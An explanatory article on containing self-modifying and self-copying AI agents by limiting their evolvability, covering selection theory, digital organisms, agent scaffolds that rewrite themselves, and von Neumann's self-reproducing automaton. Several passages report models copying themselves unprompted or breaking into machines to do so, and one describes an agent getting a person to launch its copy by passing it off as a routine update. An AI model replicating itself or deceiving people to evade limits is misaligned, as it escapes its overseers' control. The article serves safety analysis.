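# Limiting the evolvability of digital agents as a way to contain them

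## The proposal and the background it needs

Limiting evolvability is a proposed way to contain digital agents, which are programs that act on their surroundings, for instance by running commands or using websites, instead of only returning an answer. Some of these agents change from one version to the next. They copy themselves, rewrite their own code, or descend from earlier versions that did better than their rivals. An agent and all its descendants form a lineage, and evolvability is the capacity of a lineage to produce heritable variants that are better adapted. It is separate from the agent's current capability, so a weak program that mutates freely may have more evolvability than a highly capable one that nothing can alter, which has none. The proposal is to keep evolvability so low that no member of the lineage ever becomes able to build a new agent, whether a copy, a modified successor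 or a fresh design.

A software company might run a coding agent on its own servers and let it rewrite its tools. The agent can replace a slow test runner with a faster one, keep notes on which fixes worked, and save scripts for the next job, but it must never launch or design another agent. This permission and this ban are hard to separate because an agent is also software, and a simple one is little more than a loop that sends text to a language model and carries out the commands that come back. A script that runs forty tests in parallel is a few edits away from a script that runs forty agents. A ban on launching agents addresses only the last of those edits, while a limit on evolvability addresses the whole sequence by restricting what the agent may change, what a changed version passes on, or how many rounds of change can follow one another.

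Limiting an agent's evolvability differs from better-known safety strategies and could be used alongside any of them. Isolation restricts what an agent can reach, whatever it may become. Training an agent to have good aims shapes how it uses its abilities without changing the abilities themselves. Switching an agent off comes after trouble has started, and it depends on people noticing in time and knowing which machines to stop.

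### What natural selection requires

Evolution by natural selection requires that members of a population differ, that offspring inherit those differences, and that some variants leave more offspring because of them. The biologist Richard Lewontin stated these conditions in an abstract form that does not depend on DNA or cells. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, used them to argue that selection would also act on AI systems, and that the risk is therefore a question of degree. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) says that current models already meet the conditions because developers copy them, their parameters and training data vary, and people reuse the variants that perform well.

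The conditions also fit into one line of algebra. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, tracks the share qᵢ of each variant i in the population, the expected number wᵢ of offspring per parent of that variant, and the fraction Qᵢⱼ of those offspring that turn out to be of variant j. In a large population, the share of variant j in the next generation is then

qⱼ′ = (Σᵢ qᵢ wᵢ Qᵢⱼ) / (Σᵢ qᵢ wᵢ)

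which is simply the offspring of type j divided by all the offspring.

Cadotte's example is a coding agent that may copy itself to split up large tasks, where each copy inherits its parent's instructions and working notes and can revise them. In an illustration with invented numbers, nine copies in ten carry the original notes and leave one successor each. The tenth carries notes that lead it to split its work more often, and it leaves one and a half successors on average. If copying is faithful, the second variant makes up about 14 per cent of the next generation and more than 86 per cent after ten generations, though nobody chose it. This change stops if any one of the conditions fails. If all copies carry identical notes, there is nothing to select. If all copies leave equal numbers of successors, the shares change only by chance. If a copy's notes do not depend on its parent's, every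 generation starts from the same mix, regardless of which copies reproduced in the last one. A limit could therefore act on any of these conditions.

Reproduction may be less essential than this account suggests. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* simulates a population that changes through selection even though its members never reproduce. The result depends on a broad definition of Darwinian evolution (any change in the distribution of variation that comes from fitness-affecting interactions with the environment), and it applies mainly to the origin of life. Still, it points to a gap in any rule that only counts copies. Such a rule would miss a single agent that runs for months and keeps rewriting itself, because that agent has no offspring in the ordinary sense. The natural remedy is to treat each rewritten version as a successor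 of the one before. An evolving digital agent is then any agent whose successors inherit its traits with changes, random or designed.

### Genotype and phenotype in a program

Biologists separate the genotype, the information an organism inherits, from the phenotype, which is what the organism is like and what it does. In a program, the genotype is the code and stored data that pass to the next version, and the phenotype is how the program behaves when it runs. Suppose the coding agent's notes contain the line "if a test fails, run it again up to three times", and one version changes three to three hundred. This changes the genotype, but the phenotype stays the same until a test fails, and then it changes a great deal. Very different genotypes can also produce the same phenotype, as when two programs sort a list by unrelated methods and return identical results.

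Selection acts on the phenotype, since only behaviour affects which versions survive, but the next generation inherits the genotype. *Life as a Categorical Information-Handling System* describes the same division in Richard Dawkins's terms, in which replicators are copied and their "vehicles" meet the environment and do well or badly in it. This division makes a lineage harder to limit, because watching behaviour reveals only the part of the genotype that circumstances have so far brought out.

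### Digital organisms and language-model agents

Evolving digital agents fall into two families with quite separate histories. Digital organisms, one of the two, are small self-copying programs that mutate and compete inside a simulated computer. The ecologist Thomas Ray built the best-known early system, Tierra, in the early 1990s. Its programs competed for processor time and memory, and Ray gave them no goal. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, recounts that parasites appeared anyway. These programs skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from neighbours. Resistant hosts evolved in turn, followed by parasites of the parasites. Avida, which Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and C. Titus Brown designed at Caltech in 1993, gives each organism its own protected memory and rewards it for performing logic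 tasks.

In Tierra the first organism could already copy itself. *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Richards, 2026) instead started with random programs in a simulated world, each 32 bytes long and written for the Z80, a simple processor from the 1970s. The programs mutated and interacted in pairs, and those that correctly evaluated a polynomial got to interact more often. Self-copying emerged, and problem-solving evolved along with it. Rewarding computation even made compact copying routines appear sooner, which left more of the 32 bytes free for the task. So a lineage can acquire the ability to make new agents without anyone writing it in, at least in a world this small. The Z80 has a single instruction that copies a whole block of memory, so these programs needed little code to copy themselves.

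The second family consists of language-model agents that edit their own scaffold, meaning the code, prompts, tools and memory that turn a language model into an agent. The model's parameters may stay fixed while the scaffold carries the inherited changes. A leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes it as a system that keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one as a parent, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result on two sets of programming problems. The scores largely determine which agents become parents later. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) points to another system, Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its prompt, skills, memory and subordinate agents during one continuous run and can also update the underlying model.

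Digital organisms vary through random mutation, and most mutations do nothing useful, whereas a language model writes its changes with some purpose in view. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* adds that such a system can pass on what it has learned, which animals can hardly do through their genes. Agents can also borrow traits from outside their own lineage, which Open Forum compares to bacteria picking up resistance genes from unrelated species instead of waiting for the right mutation. Experience with digital organisms therefore probably understates how fast a lineage of language-model agents could change, but it is better evidence about what kinds of behaviour selection favours.

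### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

The most prominent recent treatment of both families is *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, which the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published in PNAS in April 2026. Its abstract, which The Living Library reprints, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. The abstract claims that selfish replication in the ecosystem scenario "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", even in very simple systems.

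In the breeder scenario, a team reviews ten modified versions of the coding agent every Friday and keeps the one that fixes the most bugs. The ecosystem scenario begins when versions copy themselves onto any machine that will run them, and those that spread well become common. Tierra fits the ecosystem scenario, although Ray kept it inside a simulated computer. Boudry places the Darwin Gödel Machine firmly on the breeder side because its designers chose the tests, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Much real software falls between the two, with thousands of users copying and altering models for their own reasons. Samuel Butler imagined something similar in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. *The Next Evolution*, a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, describes Butler's machines as parasites whose evolution people drive unintentionally.

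Breeding does not guarantee safety either. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people can evaluate complex systems only "phenotypically", by watching what they do, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. The changed line in the coding agent's notes is a harmless example of the same problem. How much reassurance human selection does offer is a separate dispute. A limit on evolvability would apply in both scenarios, but the case for it rests mainly on the ecosystem scenario, because there people no longer decide which variants continue.

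### The argument in five premises

The case for containing agents this way depends on five claims.

1. Grave danger begins when agents can build new agents without people.
2. Agents do not yet have this ability, and they would gain it by evolving or by modifying themselves.
3. A limit on evolvability can keep them short of it.
4. People can state the limit precisely and check whether an agent meets it.
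5. Someone can enforce the limit on everyone able to run such agents.

If all five claims hold, limiting evolvability would contain the agents. The first three imply that a limit is worth having and would work, and the last two imply that it is practical. Some of the claims are less certain than others.

Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* supports the first premise, even though it is largely a rebuttal of Hendrycks. It grants that superintelligent AIs that reproduced without human supervision could pose a grave danger to human societies. How grave is less settled. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, whereas the HUN-REN announcement of the PNAS paper warns that an efficient self-replicator would eventually divert resources that people need to live. The word "begins" also matters, since an agent that can build nothing may still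 do serious harm by other means.

Events have challenged the second premise most. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which language-model systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other machines to do so. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report for the AI company Anthropic that the stronger models they tested can replicate from start to finish in simplified trials. Michael Bailey, a security researcher interviewed in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026), denies that this amounts to full propagation. Either way, the ability is close. The premise has a second weakness, which matters more for the proposal. Müller and colleagues themselves say that the copying seen so far is not a product of evolution. It came with models that developers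 had made more capable by ordinary means, and limiting what agents may inherit or rewrite would not have stopped it. Digital organisms can show how evolving lineages behave, but because they make new agents from the start or soon after, they are not an example of a lineage that a limit held back in time.

Doubts about the third premise predate current agents. Arbital's *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement* agrees that the first very general AI systems should probably not improve themselves as fast as they can, but predicts that they would by default look for ways around a naive block, because self-improvement helps with almost any goal. The PNAS paper raises a similar worry from biology, where imperfect control tends to select for whatever evades it.

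On the fourth premise, Rana and Singh accept the distinction between breeding and ecosystem but find it hard to use in governance until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose that assessors ask of any agent system, "Can this system become a lineage?" For a limit to be usable, two assessors must be able to reach the same answer independently, before the agent has descendants.

The fifth premise concerns people more than programs. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, told Engadget that there is "nothing robust so far" for building in safeguards that would stop such a model from acting as a worm, a program that spreads itself from computer to computer. Even if every large developer obeyed a limit, someone could remove it from a downloaded copy, and that one copy could start a lineage.

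## What evolvability is and how it can be measured

Biologists have argued about the meaning of evolvability since the 1990s. Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, define it as "the genome's ability to produce adaptive variants when acted upon by the genetic system", where the genetic system means mutation and recombination. Kirschner and Gerhart (1998), in *Evolvability*, define it more broadly as any capacity to generate heritable variation in the phenotype, whether or not the variants are adaptive. *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* contrasts both definitions with the usage of the biologist David Houle, who relates the term to the variation a population already contains.

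Wagner and Altenberg's definition fits containment best, because the danger comes from working variants that do not exist yet. They compare this kind of property to solubility, which a substance has before anyone puts it in water. An agent can likewise be highly evolvable before it has changed. Under Houle's definition, a thousand identical copies of a coding agent have no evolvability, even if each is free to rewrite its tools, because the copies do not yet differ. A program that produces a thousand useless variants, on the other hand, has plenty of evolvability under Kirschner and Gerhart's definition.

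Evolvability also depends on more than the mutation rate. Wagner and Altenberg split the variability of a trait into two factors: how often the relevant genes mutate and how those mutations affect the trait. Doubling the mutation rate doesn't make a program more evolvable if every mutation breaks it.

Evolution differs from learning within one lifetime because its changes are inherited. Suppose the coding agent discovers during a job that one test fails at random. The agent has only learned if that lesson is lost when the job ends, but the lesson becomes a heritable change if it goes into notes that the next version reads. Kirschner (2013), in *Beyond Darwin*, argues that evolution and learning within a lifetime are connected even in animals. When experimenters added a growth signal called BMP4 to developing birds, the beaks grew larger and still worked, because the rest of the head adjusted.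 The processes that coordinate ordinary growth also allow a bird to survive a genetic change in beak size.

Evolvability is a capacity of a lineage, which distinguishes it from self-improvement, something an individual agent does. An agent may improve itself once and leave descendants that improve no further. Digital organisms evolve even though none of them acts to improve itself.

### How a description maps to behaviour

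The effect of a mutation depends on how a program's description, its genotype, translates into behaviour. Wagner and Altenberg recount that in the 1950s the computer scientist Richard Friedberg tried to evolve working programs by mutating their code and selecting the better ones. He failed because the mutations effectively randomised what the programs did. John Koza succeeded decades later by swapping branches of parse trees, which are tree-shaped outlines of a program's structure, so that each exchanged piece was a complete expression. Both used variation and selection, but they represented programs differently and changed them in different ways.

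Wagner and Altenberg stress modularity most. A description is modular if a change to one function mostly leaves the others alone, so that new improvements do not undo old ones. In the coding agent, the test runner might sit in its own file with a fixed way of calling it. A new version can then replace the runner without damaging the notes or the search tool. Programmers organise software this way because it is easier to maintain, and the same separation makes it easier to evolve. Limiting evolvability would therefore work against good engineering practice.

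### A hidden 20-bit target

A small search problem shows how much this can matter. A program inherits a string of 20 bits, and the search tries to match it to a target string that the program has no access to. The search starts from a random string. Each trial flips one randomly chosen bit, scores the result, and keeps the change unless the score has fallen.

Suppose first that the score is the number of correct bits. With w bits wrong, a flip corrects one of them with probability w/20, so the average wait for the next improvement is 20/w trials. From ten wrong bits the whole search takes

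20 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 58.6 trials.

*Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake* (Doerr and Doerr, 2013) proves that starting from a random string, instead of one that is exactly half right, shortens this by about half a trial. The answer is therefore about 58 trials.

Now suppose that the complete target scores one and every other string scores zero. Until the search succeeds, no flip can lower the score, so the procedure keeps every flip and the string wanders. Even with 19 bits correct, the next flip spoils one of them 19 times out of 20. Doerr and Kelley (2024), in *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem*, derive the exact expected time. Starting from i correct bits, it is

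Σ (from j = i to 19) [C(20,0) + C(20,1) + … + C(20,j)] / C(19,j),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and each term is the average time to get from j correct bits to j + 1. The last term alone is 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, and the total is about 1.1 million. Guessing a fresh random string every time would take about as long.

The two cases have the same target, mutations and rule for keeping them, and differ only in evolvability, yet one search takes about 19,000 times as long. Here the difference comes from the scoring, but the way the program is described can produce a similar one. If a fixed scrambling function transforms the string before the bits are counted, flipping a single bit changes the outcome unpredictably. The search then usually stalls at a string that no single flip improves, which is close to the problem Friedberg had.

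Evolvability therefore depends on both the lineage and its surroundings. If someone changes a test suite to report "17 of 20 tests passed" instead of only "fail", they make the agent more evolvable without changing the agent itself. This is like replacing the all-or-nothing score with the bit count.

Low evolvability does not by itself stop a lineage from reaching its target either. A computer that runs a thousand trials a second finishes the blind search's 1.1 million trials in under twenty minutes. If the target had 64 bits instead of 20, the blind search would take more than 500 million years at that speed, while the bit-by-bit search would need only about 260 trials. Low evolvability offers protection when a lineage needs many steps and none of them helps on its own.

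### Evolvability can itself evolve

In most evolutionary software, an outside procedure makes the offspring. The computer scientist Lee Spector coined the term autoconstructive evolution for systems in which the organisms make their own. Tierra and Avida are simple examples, in which all the mutations still come from outside. Spector's programs, written in a language called Push, have more control. When a program finishes, the code it has left in a designated part of its memory becomes its child. That code might be an exact copy of the program, a copy with two sections exchanged, or something assembled from fragments, and the child can inherit its parent's method of reproducing. Early evidence suggests that these methods change substantially during a run.

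Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv, in *Evolvability of the Genotype-Phenotype Relation in Populations of Self-Replicating Digital Organisms*, let evolution change how a genome is translated into behaviour. In one of their two ancestors, 8 cells of the genome described the organism's processor, 52 defined its instructions, and 18 held the code the organism used to copy itself. Each newborn organism built its processor from the description and then ran the rest of its genome on that processor. Populations of up to 20,000 evolved for a few thousand generations, with five runs in each of two settings.

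In the second setting, organisms earned extra processor time by reading numbers, transforming them and writing out the result. The ancestors had no instructions for reading or writing, but the lineages evolved them. The instruction set changed radically, while at least 90 per cent of the population always kept the original processor structure. The organisms learned the same tasks as organisms with fixed processors, and Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv saw no sign of a difference in evolutionary potential. Their experiment shows that the map from description to behaviour can evolve, but not that letting it evolve makes a lineage more evolvable overall.

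Whether selection favours evolvability for its own sake is challenging to answer, according to Andreas Wagner (2022). Kirschner suggests that it may arise as a by-product of selection for bodies that cope with changing conditions. Laboratory work has at least shown that a population's history can prepare it for later change. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes populations of bacteria that accumulated mutations in a gene for a fluorescent protein without any effect on the protein's function. When experimenters then selected for a shift from yellow to green fluorescence, the populations with this hidden variation adapted faster.

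Such changes can be slow under random mutation. In a simulation that Wagner and Altenberg present, the variability of a trait under selection rose gradually over about 4,000 generations, much more slowly than the trait itself changed. Language-model agents can make such changes faster because they can edit the procedure that produces their successors. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that writes instructions for the next modification was designed by hand and stays fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends that system by putting the agent and the procedure for modifying it into one editable program. An assessment of such a lineage could go out of date after a single edit.

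### When a language model writes the changes

Mutating program text one character at a time allows a huge number of possible changes. Designers of genetic programming, the field that evolves programs, therefore usually restrict mutation to meaningful units such as whole if/else blocks, as *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) explains. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman, Jain and colleagues instead used a language model to generate mutations, reasoning that it can approximate the changes a human programmer would make. Their system generated hundreds of thousands of working Python programs that produced walking robots in a simulated world, although the original model had seen no examples from that world in training.

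According to *GAVEL* (2024), the model in that work had learned from changes recorded on the code-sharing site GitHub and the programmers' notes about them. Each mutation thus draws on edits that other people made to unrelated programs. An agent can also borrow from outside its lineage more directly, for example by taking a routine for retrying failed downloads from a public library in a single step. *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024) describes evolutionary operators of this kind as radically different from those of genetic programming.

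In the 20-bit problem, such a proposer could reach the target in one trial if an error message printed the expected string, even under the all-or-nothing score. Capping random mutation would not prevent this. Copying files exactly removes accidental errors but keeps every deliberate edit. Capping the size of edits is not much better, because one line that loads a library can add thousands of lines of tested code.

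A model's foresight is also limited. It may keep proposing similar programs, a problem *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) examines in program evolution. The quality of its proposals also depends on the model, which the lineage need not own or inherit. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) moved one evolved scaffold from GPT-5-mini to the larger GPT-5, and its score on a set of software repair tasks rose from 49 to 57 per cent. This shows a gain in capability, but the scaffold also calls on a model when it rewrites itself, so a better model could suddenly make a lineage more evolvable without changing anything it inherits.

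### Candidate measures

Biologists have a standard measure of Houle's kind of evolvability in living populations. Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvability*, give it as I = V/μ², where μ is the average value of a trait and V is the part of its variance that offspring inherit directly. It predicts the proportional change per generation when selection on the trait is as strong as selection on fitness. The median for morphological traits is 0.23 per cent. At that rate, a trait would take about 300 generations to double. The measure is zero for the thousand identical coding agents because they have no variation to inherit, even if they can rewrite themselves freely.

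A more direct approach is to produce many offspring and count the share that improve on their parent. In the bit-counting version of the 20-bit problem, that share is w/20. It starts near one half and falls to one twentieth when a single bit is wrong, although the mutations and the map have not changed. The measure therefore mixes evolvability with how much room for improvement remains. It also misses changes that do nothing now but help later, such as the hidden mutations in the bacteria, and it can miss rare improvements. Under the all-or-nothing score, an assessor who tested a thousand offspring would almost certainly find no improvement, even though a fast computer could bring the lineage to the target within hours. At 95 per cent confidence, zero successes in a thousand trials are compatible with a true rate as high as three in a thousand.

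Counting the new behaviours an agent can reach within a few changes measures evolvability without having to define what counts as better. Any 20-bit string has 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350 others within three flips, and an assessor could run them all. Real agents have no natural unit of change, since one edit by a language model may alter a digit or replace a module. Their behaviours are also hard to count. For example, the edit that raised the coding agent's retries from three to three hundred has no visible effect until a test fails.

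Wang and colleagues judge an agent by its whole line of descent. Biologists call an ancestor and all its descendants a clade, and the estimate for agent a pools the test results of its clade:

estimate(a) = tasks passed by a and its descendants / tasks attempted by a and its descendants.

Suppose agent A passes 6 tasks out of 10 and its two children pass 5 and 4. Agent B passes only 4, but its children pass 6 and 8. A is the better coder, but B is estimated to be the better ancestor, because B and its children pass 18 out of 30 in total, compared with 15 out of 30 for A and its children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine favours agents like B when it chooses which to modify next, so it selects for evolvability by design.

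Wang and colleagues examined this distinction on 60 software repair tasks by correlating the estimate each method used to guide its search with the best score later found among an agent's descendants. The correlation was 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.444 for a similar system, which both use the agent's own benchmark results, and 0.778 for the clade estimate. These figures give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the clade estimate drops to 0.512, against 0.406 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.444 for the similar system, so its advantage on these tasks is less secure than the weighted figures suggest. The advantage was larger on a second set of coding problems. Starting from an agent that solved 40 per cent of the 60 tasks, the clade-based method reached 56.7 per cent in less than half the computing time the Darwin Gödel Machine took to reach 53.3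 per cent. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a later result of 78.3 per cent on the same tasks, but with a different model, so the search method's contribution is hard to isolate.

The clade estimate is flawed as a safety measure because it requires descendants, so an assessor must let the lineage evolve to learn whether doing so was safe. The underlying theory also assumes that earlier tests do not affect later ones. This is true in a laboratory, but not for an agent whose ancestors left files, accounts or running programs behind.

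### What a limit would have to bound

The theoretical quantity behind the estimate is nevertheless close to what containment needs. Wang and colleagues define it, in its simplest form, as the expected value of the highest score in an agent's clade by the end of the search:

E[max U(a′)], taken over a and all its descendants a′,

where U is performance on coding tasks. If U is instead 1 for an agent that can build a new agent and 0 for any other, this expectation becomes the probability that at least one member of the lineage gains that ability. A limit on evolvability would have to keep this probability below some small figure.

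The number of successors matters as much as the odds for each. If each successor independently had a one-in-a-million chance of gaining the ability, the chance that at least one would gain it would be 0.1 per cent with a thousand successors and 63 per cent with a million. Assuming independence is optimistic, because later versions build on earlier ones, as in the 58-trial search. The bound must therefore cover a stated number of successors and the whole sequence of changes that leads to them.

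The bound must also hold for every source of variation, including any code the agent can copy and any language model that someone might connect later, and in environments that reward partial progress. If the lineage can edit its procedure for making successors, the bound must cover the edited procedures too. An assessor can't calculate a number for any of this until U is defined, which means deciding which programs count as able to build a new agent.

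## What counts as building a new agent

An agent can bring a new agent into existence in several ways, and a limit need not prevent all of them. For the coding agent, five such acts are, in roughly rising order of difficulty:

1. Starting another instance of itself. The agent runs its own launch command again, on the same server and under the same account.
2. Copying itself to another machine. It moves its files to a different computer, installs what they need and starts them there.
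3. Producing a modified successor. It edits its prompt, tools or code and launches the changed version.
4. Assembling an agent from a description. It follows a written design, perhaps one it found online, and joins a model, a scaffold and some tools into an agent that may have nothing in common with itself.
5. Designing and training a new model. It chooses an architecture, gathers data and trains a fresh set of parameters.

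The order is only approximate. Changing one line of notes and restarting is easier than moving to a rented server. How hard the move is depends on what the agent has to take with it. If it calls a model that a company hosts, its own files may fit in an email, but every copy needs that company's service. If it runs an open-weight model, a copy doesn't need a company's permission, but it must include the model's parameters, which can take hundreds of gigabytes.

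Modified successors also vary widely. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, sort self-improving systems by whether they change prompts, stored memory and skills, model parameters, or scaffold code. They also borrow a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At the lowest level, a program alters its code without getting better, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection. At a higher level, it improves within a fixed method, and at the highest, it improves its own ability to improve. Anyone limiting evolvability has to consider even the lowest level, because selection can favour a change that nobody meant as an improvement.

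### Hard cases

Suppose the coding agent writes a script that sends an error log to a language model and prints the reply. The script isn't an agent, because nothing acts on the reply. It becomes an agent if the coding agent adds a loop that carries out whatever commands the reply contains. A rule against calling models would ban both scripts, even though the first is harmless, so the rule has to depend on whether a model's output leads to action.

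It is harder to say who built the new agent. Suppose an agent emails one of the developer's colleagues to ask for a second copy of itself on a spare server, and the colleague types the command. The agent didn't launch the copy itself, but no program builds another entirely alone. Zhang and colleagues point out that even copying a file relies on the operating system's copy command. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* notes that when researchers evolve neural networks, an outside algorithm usually copies the network and adds the mutations.

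The mathematician John von Neumann met the same difficulty when he asked how a machine could reproduce. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which Arthur Burks completed and published in 1966 after von Neumann's death, he imagined a machine that assembles others from a stock of elementary parts. He warned that choosing parts that are too large and capable defines the problem away. If a part can already do everything a living organism does, assembling such parts explains nothing about reproduction. He thought only common sense could determine how large the parts should be.

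If an agent builds another with the help of a colleague who launches whatever arrives by email, the colleague counts as a very large part. Von Neumann would have excluded such a part because he wanted to explain reproduction, but someone trying to contain an agent has to consider it, or the agent could spread simply by asking. Most cases can be settled by asking whether the new agent would exist if the first had not acted, and whether a person who understood what they were launching decided to launch it. If the colleague understood the request and agreed, people still control reproduction, as in the breeder scenario. If the agent described its copy as a routine software update, the colleague supplied only labour, and the agent has in effect built another without people. Someone who approves two hundred requests a day without reading them is a borderline case, probably closer to the second.

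The same questions apply to systems that divide the work among their parts. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the language model and the program around it build the successor together. Rana and Singh likewise want assessors to examine the whole agentic system around a model.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

Von Neumann described his solution in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. His automaton floats in a container with a practically unlimited supply of about 10 to 15 kinds of loose parts, and it consists of three machines and a description.

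The constructor, A, reads φ(X), the description of any machine X, and builds X from loose parts. The copier, B, duplicates a description without interpreting it. The controller, C, operates the other two in the right order. The description is φ(A+B+C), which specifies all three machines.

When the machine reproduces, C first has B make two copies of the description. A uses up one copy as it builds a new A+B+C. C then attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it. The offspring has everything its parent had, so it can repeat the process.

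The automaton uses its description both as instructions, which the constructor follows, and as data, which the copier duplicates without interpreting. Reproduction needs both uses. If there were no copier, the constructor would build a machine that has no description and therefore cannot reproduce. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) denies that such a machine is a descendant, because it carries no copy of its parent. A copier alone would only produce more descriptions. Copying the description without interpreting it also avoids an infinite regress, which would arise if the description had to include instructions for writing itself out, since those instructions would need describing too.

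This arrangement also allows offspring to be more complex than their parents, because the constructor can build any machine that its parts allow if it has the description. Suppose the automaton carries a fourth machine, D, which does some other job. Its description is then φ(A+B+C+D), and its offspring inherit D. If a copying error changes the description of D into that of an improved version, D′, the next constructor to use it builds D′, and the copier passes the change on to every later generation. Errors in the descriptions of A, B or C mostly produce offspring that cannot reproduce. If a parent's D breaks but the description stays intact, the offspring still get a working D.

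A constructor that faithfully follows its instructions adds nothing to them, so any extra complexity must come from copying errors filtered by selection or from an author who writes better instructions. A language-model agent that edits its own scaffold is such an author, so it can produce modified successors much more easily than von Neumann's automaton could.

Reproducing in this way does not guarantee much evolvability. According to *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), von Neumann fully solved self-reproduction but answered only in principle the question of how complexity grows. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first complete implementation of his machine in 1995, in a simulated grid of cells. Its body took up 6,329 cells and its description 145,315. Machines of this kind are so fragile that most random changes destroy them.

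An ordinary computer already provides much of this machinery. A program's stored text serves as its description, which the operating system copies as data and the processor runs as instructions. To start a second instance, the coding agent therefore needs only permission to use the computer's constructor and copier.

### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann wanted to explain why machine tools make things simpler than themselves, while organisms produce offspring as complex as they are and, over many generations, more complex ones. He concluded that automata below some minimum number of parts can make only simpler automata, while those above it can make equally or more complex ones, in a process that can become "explosive". By complexity, which he called "complication", he meant how difficult and involved a machine's operations are, not how intricately it is built. He admitted that the idea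 was vague and never defined it precisely.

A machine crosses the threshold when it can reproduce while carrying something extra that can change and improve, as D does. Copying alone is not enough. According to Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann thought bare self-replication trivial, since crystals achieve it without growing more complex. Replication also doesn't require a universal constructor, which could build any machine. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls it "absurdly overkill" for that purpose.

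Whether an agent crosses the threshold also depends on its environment. Von Neumann held that it is meaningless to call an automaton good or bad without saying what environment it works in. In Richards's experiment, the processor did part of the copying. Cloud companies similarly leave an agent less to build, because they rent out servers and hosted models. An agent could therefore cross the threshold without changing, if someone gave it a payment card to rent these services.

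In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry write that reaching the complexity needed for further evolution "may be a more critical milestone" than artificial general intelligence, which they consider an arbitrary point on a scale of cognitive ability. A lineage past that threshold could acquire abilities that its makers never gave it. In its announcement of their paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but manipulates the mammals it infects.

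The rabies virus shows that a replicator can do harm without being clever. It is weaker evidence that danger follows soon after the threshold, because rabies evolved among real hosts over a very long time. Boudry makes the related objection that the coronavirus that caused COVID-19 got its dangerous traits from long evolution in the wild, not from anything like a self-improvement loop in a sandbox. Tierra's parasites harmed nothing outside their simulated computer. So the threshold is a good place to put a limit, but how soon danger follows after crossing it depends on what the lineage can reach and how fast it changes.

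Zhang and colleagues instead place the decisive threshold at introspection, which they define as a system's ability to simulate its own operations well enough to find and correct its faults. They conjecture that self-improvement eventually stalls in systems without introspection, and judge that current language models have not reached this threshold. They also prove that a program needs a full description of itself to direct changes to every part of itself. However, the proof covers only self-contained programs, which excludes agents that rent a model or borrow code. Selection can also work without introspection, as it does in digital organisms.

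### Self-printing programs

One might hope to contain software by giving it a programming language in which it cannot write out a copy of itself. Any fully general language, meaning one that can express every possible computation, rules this out. The following line of Python is a complete program that prints exactly its own text:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The first half stores a string under the name c. The second half replaces the "%r" in that string with the string itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The doubled percent sign prints as a single one. So the string is used first as a template and then as the text that fills it, which is how von Neumann's automaton uses its description. Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine.

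The logician Stephen Kleene had already proved a more general result, his second recursion theorem. For any mechanical procedure f that turns the text of one program into the text of another, there is some program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. This means a programmer can always write a program as if its own source text were available to it. If f(x) is the program "print x", then e prints its own text. If f(x) is "print x with the retry limit raised to 300", then e prints a copy of itself with that higher limit.

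To prove this, for any program x, let d(x) be the program "run x on its own text, then run the program that comes out". Let v be the program that turns any input x into f(d(x)), and let e be d(v). Running e first runs v on its own text, which gives f(d(v)), and then runs that program. Since d(v) is e, that program is f(e), so e does whatever f(e) does. Here too, v is both the program that runs and the text it works on.

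The theorem guarantees that the language contains self-copying programs, though a given lineage may never produce one. Removing them all would mean giving up generality, for instance by limiting an agent to a fixed menu of commands. That may be enough for a thermostat, but a coding agent has to write arbitrary programs. An inspector could try to reject self-copying programs one by one, but no general method can decide what every program will do.

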